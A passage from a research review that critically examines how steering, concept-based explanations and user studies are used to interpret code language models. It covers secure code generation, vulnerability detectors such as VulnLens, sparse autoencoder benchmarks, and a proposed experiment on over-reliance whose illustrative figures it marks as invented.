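Steering increased the share of programs that both work and are secure in every model, by 4 percentage points on average, though StarCoder2's 0.9-point gain is within the margin of error. It did little harm to working code, unlike Tahimic and Cheng's steering. Reversing the direction lowered the share in four of the six models, as expected if the direction influences security.

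Wendlinger and colleagues tested random directions of the same length only on Llama 3.1. The result was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.7% without steering, so disturbing the model at random doesn't explain the rise to 52.9% with steering. But among Llama 3.1's working programs, the secure share was 61.9% with steering, 61.5% without it and 60.9% with random directions, and these differences are within the margins of error. Nearly all of the gain came from more programs working. Perhaps the secure snippets were also better code in other ways, and the direction partly represents that.

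In the other five models, the secure share of working programs rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points. This effect is more specific, but Wendlinger and colleagues report no random-direction control for these models, where it would be most useful.

Results on a second benchmark, CWEval, strengthen the case that steering affects security itself. CWEval has more than 100 tasks in Python, C, C++, Go and JavaScript, and it checks security by running the programs. The steering direction still came from Python alone. Across four models, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 14–19% to 17–20%. The secure share of working programs, calculated by dividing the published rates, rose from about 41% to 45% for Llama 3.1 and from about 40% to 49% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. About four in five programs from the steered models were still broken, insecure or both.

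### Does the security concept split by type of weakness?

The label "improper memory handling" would be more useful to a reviewer than "insecure", so Wendlinger and colleagues sorted insecure snippets into four groups: unsafe use of `eval` (which runs text as code), unsafe deserialisation (turning stored data back into objects), improper memory handling and poor input validation. In Llama 3.1, a linear classifier could partly separate the groups using a two-dimensional summary of the activations.

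They write that these finer concepts appear around layers 20 to 25, after the general concept of security. Their figures suggest otherwise, since the classifier's F1 score peaked at 0.72 in layer 14 and was between 0.44 and 0.48 in layers 20 to 25. Layer 14 is also within the range where steering with the general direction worked best.

More importantly, they never steered with a direction for a single type, so there is no evidence that the model uses these distinctions when it writes code. A snippet's subject, such as a call to `eval`, may be enough to identify its type, as with the types of weakness in the C study by Melo and colleagues. A suitable test would be to steer with the memory direction and check whether memory flaws become rarer while the other three types stay as common as before.

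### Taking the explanation away

When a detector takes explanations as part of its input, researchers don't need to change its activations to test whether it uses them. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a detector, VulnLens, in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*. GPT-5.4 describes each C or C++ function from seven angles, such as data flow, memory accesses and object lifetimes. It isn't given the correct answer and is instructed not to give a verdict. A separate detector, trained on 1,000 functions, then takes the code and the descriptions as input.

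The table gives results in percent for 526 test functions from PrimeVul, about half of them vulnerable.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanations | 75.5 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 77.2 |
| Same detector, explanations withheld in testing | 71.3 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 67.1 |
| Separate detector trained on code alone | 67.9 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 |
| Trained with other functions' explanations | 62.0 | 59.8 | 75.6 | 66.8 |

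Withholding the explanations lowers the detector's F1 by 10.1 points. Trad and colleagues treat this drop as a test of how much the detector relies on explanations. They caution that it doesn't measure the benefit of having them, because the detector was never trained on code without explanations. They consider the 7.3-point gain over the code-only detector the cleaner estimate of that benefit.

Their caution is justified, and the drop in F1 overstates how much worse the detector performs without explanations. It is still more accurate than the code-only detector. It mainly flags fewer functions, so its precision rises and its recall falls. Flagging every function would give almost the same F1 (67.2, compared with the detector's 67.1) but far lower accuracy than the detector's 71.3%.

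A less disruptive test would give the trained detector another function's explanations at test time. The input would look normal but describe the wrong code. Trad and colleagues shuffled explanations only during training. Their result shows that the detector needs matching pairs to learn, but it doesn't show how the trained detector uses a particular explanation.

A detector may also rely on explanations without depending on their accuracy. Two reviewers rated about 98% and 99% of a sample of GPT-5.4's descriptions as fully correct, compared with 58% and 66% for a smaller model's descriptions. Yet a detector trained on the smaller model's descriptions scored 76.4, less than a point below the one trained on GPT-5.4's, so it can evidently reach good verdicts from descriptions that contain errors. The descriptions also record how GPT-5.4 interpreted the function. A user who sees all seven doesn't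 learn which of them, if any, changed the detector's verdict.

### Sparse autoencoders and their benchmarks

Anyone who wants to remove a concept with a sparse autoencoder first has to choose an autoencoder, and the benchmarks for doing so are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used collection. Two of them work by deleting features:

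- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for instance one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* deletes the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession, then measures how much more this damages that classifier than those for other professions.

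In both cases, the deletion affects a separately trained classifier and not the text that the language model writes.

Chanin trained several autoencoders on Gemma 2 and scored them during training. When he deleted 500 features at a time, both scores fell over time, as if training made an autoencoder worse. On artificial data he built with known true features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. He advises against using either measure. The most reliable of the six measures was a prediction test with 113 datasets, which involves no editing. His tests used ordinary text and artificial data, so they don't show how the measures would behave on programming concepts.

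Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretation, prediction and causal editing. A successful edit with a trained feature is therefore weak evidence that training produced a meaningful feature, unless random features do worse on the same task.

For code, this suggests a stricter version of Tahimic and Cheng's control. They compared the feature their search selected with a single unrelated feature. Researchers could run the same search over an equal number of random features and steer with the one it selects. If that also repaired about 4% of wrong solutions, the trained autoencoder would have contributed nothing to the result.

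Simpler methods can beat sparse autoencoders at steering as well as at prediction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of steering a model's output into a chosen language. Directions from averages of the original activations scored 84.5, while directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

### From an average effect to one explanation

Successful steering supports a claim about an average effect, such as "adding this direction at this strength made this model write secure, working code 4 points more often on these tasks". It doesn't show whether the concept mattered for the particular function a user wants explained, because a direction can influence a model's output in some cases and not in others.

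A tool with access to the model's activations could run the test on each warning. For example, a detector might flag a function with a probability of 0.90 and name "freed pointer" as the reason. The tool removes the direction with that label, for this function only, and the probability falls to 0.35. It then restores that direction and removes 20 control directions that are about as active, one at a time, and the probability stays between 0.86 and 0.93. The user may then conclude that this warning depended on the direction labelled "freed pointer".

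That conclusion is narrower than "the detector flagged the function because it uses freed memory". The label could still be wrong. The model may also have needed other concepts, and the edit may have worked through a route that the unedited model doesn't use. If the probability had stayed at 0.88, the concept might have been irrelevant or the model might have stored it twice. Either way, the tool shouldn't present the explanation as the reason for the warning.

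A similar test could check CoCoA's explanation of the less-than sign. If the explanation is that the model treats `<` as a type bracket and therefore predicts Java, researchers could shift the sign's activation from the centre of the type-bracket cluster to the centre of the comparison cluster:

z′ = z − c_bracket + c_comparison

The probability of Java should fall, and by more than it does after a shift of the same length towards an unrelated cluster. If it doesn't, the model may still represent the sign as a type bracket, but the test doesn't support the claim that this representation led it to predict Java.

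## Studies with developers and annotators

A study with people can measure whether they like an explanation, whether it matches their own reasoning, or whether they make better decisions with it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a function, explaining that "the pointer `buf` is used after the program has freed it". A reviewer who already suspected `buf` may find this explanation clear and report a flaw that doesn't exist. The explanation would score well on the first two measures and badly on the third. Only the third shows whether people's trust is calibrated, but the published studies of concept-level explanations for code mostly measure the first two.

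### CoCoA's 37 percentage points

Sharma and colleagues report in their abstract that concepts improved "human-centric explainability" by 37 percentage points over Integrated Gradients. The figure comes from three annotators, all researchers with experience in programming languages and software analysis. For each case, they saw a code snippet, the programming language the model had predicted, the highest-scoring token, a word cloud of that token's cluster, and a language model's explanation of the cluster. They then answered yes or no to whether the token by itself indicates which language the code is in, and whether the cluster helps with the prediction.

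The answer was yes in 24.3% of cases for the token and in 48.6% for the cluster. The 37.0% covers cases where the token wasn't enough but the cluster helped. The main text presents it as a share of all cases, but the appendix can be read as giving a share of only the cases where the token wasn't enough. The table shows both readings as percentages of all cases.

| | 37.0% of all cases | 37.0% of cases where the token wasn't enough |
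|---|---|---|
| Token was enough | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Token wasn't enough, cluster helped | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| Token wasn't enough, cluster didn't help | 38.7 | 47.7 |

So even on the more favourable reading, neither the token nor the cluster helped in 38.7% of cases.

The abstract also says that concepts "disambiguated token roles". If so, clusters should have helped mostly when the token was unclear. On the main text's reading, they helped in 49% of the cases where the token wasn't enough and in 48% of those where it was. On the appendix's reading, the figures are 37% and 85%. Both calculations assume that the published percentages cover the same set of judgements. The annotators seem to have found some clusters informative about the language, but not particularly in the cases where the token wasn't enough.

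The comparison is also biased towards the clusters, because the token had to indicate the language by itself while the cluster only had to help. Annotators had no way to report that a cluster had misled them, so adding clusters could only raise the total. They also saw only one token, although Integrated Gradients scores every token in the snippet. A fairer study would show some annotators several high-scoring tokens and others the same tokens with clusters, and ask both groups the same question.

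More importantly, both questions are about the code, not the model. An annotator who sees a cluster full of PHP opening tags can correctly say that it points to PHP, whatever the model based its prediction on. The study therefore measures plausibility. The language model's explanation may have encouraged such answers, because the prompt for it revealed the programming language. Researchers could test how much the fluent explanation influenced annotators' answers by pairing some snippets with a cluster from an unrelated token and having the language model explain that cluster too.

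The annotators agreed moderately well. Sharma and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement P with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The expert annotators' kappa was 0.577 for the token question and 0.525 for the cluster question. If annotators say yes 48.6% of the time, two of them agree by chance in about 50% of cases, so a kappa of 0.525 means that they agreed on whether a cluster helped in about 76% of cases. The paper doesn't report how many cases the annotators judged, so readers can't work out the margin of error.

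The study only asked people to identify programming languages, which they can often do at a glance. Sharma and colleagues also tried their method on compilation errors, but report that the attribution scores were unstable. They claim only that the explanations can be valuable for simpler tasks.

### What people said about CodeQ

Khati and colleagues invited 86 people to a survey about CodeQ and kept 37 complete responses, from 15 researchers and 22 students. Each participant saw five Python completions and five Java tests. They marked the tokens they thought were responsible for each output and judged whether it was correct. After that, they saw CodeQ's explanations and rated them. The table gives some of the ratings in percent.

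| Statement about CodeQ | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for fine-tuning a model | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| Useful for interpreting a model's output | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| Useful for inferring causal relationships | 81 | 11 | 8 |
| Useful for debugging a model | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| Syntax-tree explanations are informative | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Syntax-tree graphics are easy to read | 52 | 27 | 21 |

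Participants were most enthusiastic about fine-tuning, though none of them did any in the study. They were less sure about debugging, perhaps because they could more easily imagine trying it with the graphics in front of them. The 81% approval for causal relationships shows why approval is a poor test of an explanation, since CodeQ's rationales don't establish causes and participants had no way to check whether they did.

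The survey didn't compare CodeQ's explanations with any other kind. Some participants commented that token-level methods are too fine-grained, but they didn't rate a token-level explanation of the same outputs. Khati and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and the lack of a realistic programming task, and they advise caution about claims that CodeQ would help in everyday work.

The CodeQ study came close to measuring how explanations affect decisions. Before seeing CodeQ's explanations, participants judged whether each of ten outputs was correct, and eight were wrong. If they had judged again afterwards, the researchers could have counted the errors participants newly caught and the correct judgements they abandoned. Some participants would also have needed to judge twice without CodeQ, because a second look can help even without an explanation. The paper doesn't report how accurate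 the original judgements were.

### When people and the model pick different tokens

Khati and colleagues also used Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap behind CoCoA's sensitivity index, to compare the tokens people marked with the ones CodeQ selected. The average was 0.074 for Python completions and 0.306 for Java tests. Two sets of seven tokens that share one contain 13 different tokens, so their similarity is 1/13, or 0.077. The researchers conclude that the model's reasoning diverges meaningfully from that of experts.

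These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two sets of seven tokens picked at random would average a similarity of about 0.08 in a 50-token prompt and about 0.02 in a 200-token prompt. The result for completions could therefore be no better than chance or several times better. The similarity also depends on the size of the sets. If a person marks two tokens and both are among CodeQ's seven, the similarity is still only 2/7, or 0.29.

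It would be even more useful to know how similar the participants' choices were to each other. A score of 0.074 with CodeQ would be unremarkable if two programmers typically scored 0.10 with each other, but if they typically scored 0.60, there would be a real difference to explain.

If the difference is real, the model may have relied on tokens that a programmer would ignore. Alternatively, CodeQ may have selected the wrong tokens, or just one of several sets that would each have been enough. The participants may also have been wrong about the model, since they could only guess why it had generated a token and probably gave the reason they would have had for writing it.

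The last possibility is especially likely with these examples because most of the outputs were wrong, and an expert who knows the right answer has no good reason to give for a wrong one. A faithful explanation of an error might name irrelevant tokens because the model relied on them. Low similarity would then count in CodeQ's favour and could warn a developer to check the output. Reporting the similarity separately for correct and incorrect outputs would help, although two correct outputs are too few for a reliable comparison.

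Low similarity alone therefore does not show that either the model or the explanation is faulty. To find out whether the explanation is wrong, researchers could delete the tokens that people marked from the prompt, then restore them and delete the tokens CodeQ selected. If the model's original prediction becomes much less likely only when people's tokens are missing, CodeQ probably selected the wrong tokens. If it becomes much less likely only when CodeQ's tokens are missing, the model and the programmers probably do rely on different evidence. Whether that difference is a fault depends on how well the model's evidence works on new code.

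Participants also often accepted CodeQ's rationales even though these had little similarity to their own. Agreement was 53.6% for completions and 62% for tests. Participants may have recognised good reasons they had overlooked, or found it easy to agree with any sensible-looking set of tokens. Having them rate a few random rationales as well would have shown which explanation was correct.

### Ratings of FeatureSHAP and of tree displays

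The survey by Vitale and colleagues also had 37 participants. They recruited from their academic network, and only seven participants worked in industry, although they call it a practitioner survey. Each person rated FeatureSHAP's explanations of six outputs from GPT-4.1-nano (three programs and three code summaries). The more a part of the input had influenced the output, the more strongly the explanation highlighted it.

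In a survey by Vitale and colleagues, the median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were mostly 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the faithfulness question asked whether participants agreed that the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the output. People can't observe that, so their answers measure plausibility. Vitale and colleagues concede that their survey relies on people's perceptions and that they can't claim the explanations match the model's internal process.

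The researchers say in their abstract that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions. In their survey, they asked participants whether the highlighting would help people accept, modify or reject an output, but nobody had to make that choice. They also deliberately did not consider whether the outputs were correct, so they couldn't have distinguished good decisions from bad ones.

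The written comments suggest that the explanations could help or mislead developers. One participant noticed that the model had given little weight to a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) and planned to write a better prompt. Another worried that they "might mistakenly accept" code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the other requirements. For example, if a prompt asks for a file search that ignores case and sorts the results, but only the sorting is highlighted, one developer may take this as a warning to check the handling of case, while another may check only the sorting.

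Vitale and colleagues also tested faithfulness without relying on opinions. They inserted a requirement from an unrelated task into each prompt and kept only the cases where the output did not change. A good method should give the inserted text a score near zero in these cases. For programs generated by GPT-4.1-nano, the inserted text's average score was 0.025 with FeatureSHAP, 0.107 with a token-level method and 0.163 with random scores.

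However, the researchers also asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to guess the scores from the prompt and the output. It gave the inserted text an average of 0.014, which isn't significantly different from FeatureSHAP's result. FeatureSHAP did better than the guesses on programs written by three other models. GPT-5-mini could guess without testing how the model that wrote the program responds to changes in its prompt, because an unrelated requirement looks out of place. A plausible guess can pass this test too. A harder version would insert text that looks relevant but has no effect.

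*Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023) describes a user study of displays much like those of ASTrust. Participants rated the usefulness of explanations for four Python samples. Depending on the survey, they saw these as a full syntax tree, a partial tree or a plain sequence of tokens. Unlike the CodeQ survey, this study includes a token-level display, so it can show whether people prefer trees. But people may prefer the display that looks most like their programming tools, even if another would help them find more errors.

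### Explanations and over-reliance

A convincing explanation may do harm by making people check less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI decision aids, whether or not the AI was right. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise cites evidence that even incorrect explanations increase reliance. If this holds for code, the explanations that people rated highly in the surveys may also discourage them from checking.

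Relying more on generated code can sometimes help developers, however. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of research on AI in programming tools, describes developers who accept generated code without checking it enough, but it also cites cases in which developers reject correct code because it is complex or comes without an explanation. An explanation that leads them to accept that code helps them. An experiment therefore has to count acceptances of correct and incorrect code separately.

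Some explanations may have no effect. Commercial tools sometimes highlight tokens according to the probability the model gave them, but this didn't change programmers' behaviour in one study that *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites. Cues that flag likely errors, however, can draw programmers' attention to those errors. This may be because a model can give a low probability to a harmless variable name and a high probability to a dangerous function call. ASTrust might have the same problem, since it also reports the model's confidence, grouped by syntax.

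Researchers have begun to run controlled experiments on code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants review code changes, accept or reject each one, and give their reasons. After a pilot with five people, the researchers added a condition that shows only the AI's recommendation, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. Some pilot participants finished so quickly that they had probably reviewed the code only superficially, so such studies should also record how long each decision takes.

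None of these studies tests whether people make better decisions about code with a concept-level explanation than without one. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere in this fast-growing literature, but Khati and colleagues still listed a task-based evaluation of CodeQ as future work in 2026.

### The missing experiment

In such an experiment, programmers could review functions with the help of a vulnerability detector. The detector labels each function "vulnerable" or "safe", and the participant accepts or rejects the label. The researchers know the correct labels because each function either has a documented flaw or is a repaired version that experts have checked. No participant should see both versions of the same function, since comparing them would reveal the flaw.

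Each participant would be randomly assigned to one of four groups:

- The no-explanation group sees only the verdict.
- The token-level group also sees the highest-scoring tokens.
- The concept-level group sees the concept behind the verdict, such as "freed pointer".
- The wrong-concept group sees an equally fluent explanation with a concept that the detector didn't use.

To choose the concepts, the researchers would remove candidates from the detector's activations one at a time. The concept-level group would get a concept whose removal changes the verdict. The wrong-concept group would get one that fits the function's subject but whose removal does not change the verdict, even when the researchers also remove related concepts that might store the same information. For a function that allocates, uses and frees a buffer, for example, "bounds check" might be a convincing alternative to "freed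 pointer". The explanations should be equally long, in case people find longer ones more persuasive.

Suppose that everyone reviews 20 functions, for which the detector gives 14 right verdicts and 6 wrong ones, and that the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 50% | 67.5% |
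| Token-level | 77% | 48% | 68.3% |
| Concept-level | 88% | 40% | 73.6% |
| Wrong concept | 87% | 39% | 72.6% |

Concept-level explanations simply make people more willing to accept the detector's verdicts. This raises the share of correct decisions by 6 percentage points compared with no explanation (last column), because 70% of the verdicts are right. But people also reject fewer of the wrong verdicts, and false explanations help them almost as much as true ones. If the detector were right half the time, the same behaviour would raise the share of correct decisions by only 1.5 points, from 62.5% to 64%.

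With good explanations, the concept-level group would reject more wrong verdicts than the no-explanation group without accepting fewer right ones, and it would do better than the wrong-concept group. This can only happen if some wrong verdicts come with visibly bad reasons. If the method can output only plausible concepts such as "freed pointer", but the detector's mistakes come from function length, reviewers get no hint that anything is wrong.

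Existing studies offer solutions to practical problems in study design. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) uses the code programmers submit to measure whether they adopt generated code, because their stated intentions may differ from what they do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) assigns each participant to one of five conditions and deducts $0.25 from a bonus for every incorrect judgement about problems in physics, chemistry or mathematics. A similar penalty would give reviewers a reason to read the code. It should be the same for accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one, or people will favour the mistake with the smaller penalty.

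The detector's error rate needs to be the same in every group. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people create diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, so a group that saw more mistakes might become more sceptical regardless of its explanations. Errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so reviewers who see a detector make an obvious mistake may not conclude that it is unreliable in general.

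Instructions that encourage participants to distrust the AI would hide the over-reliance that this experiment is meant to detect. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* describes a study that deliberately used such instructions to find out how well people can check the AI's work. Asking participants to judge each function before they see the verdict would also hide over-reliance, because it reduces it, and it takes more effort. A second version of the experiment could warn half of each group about a particular accidental cue. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of image classifiers, the concept-based method helped only people who had such a warning.

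The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing surveys. Researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong verdicts in each of the two groups they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that people reject. If each person judges six wrong verdicts, that is about 65 people per group, or 260 in total. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Recruiting that many experienced programmers would be expensive, but a company that already pays people to review a detector's warnings could run much of the experiment as part of those reviewers' normal work.
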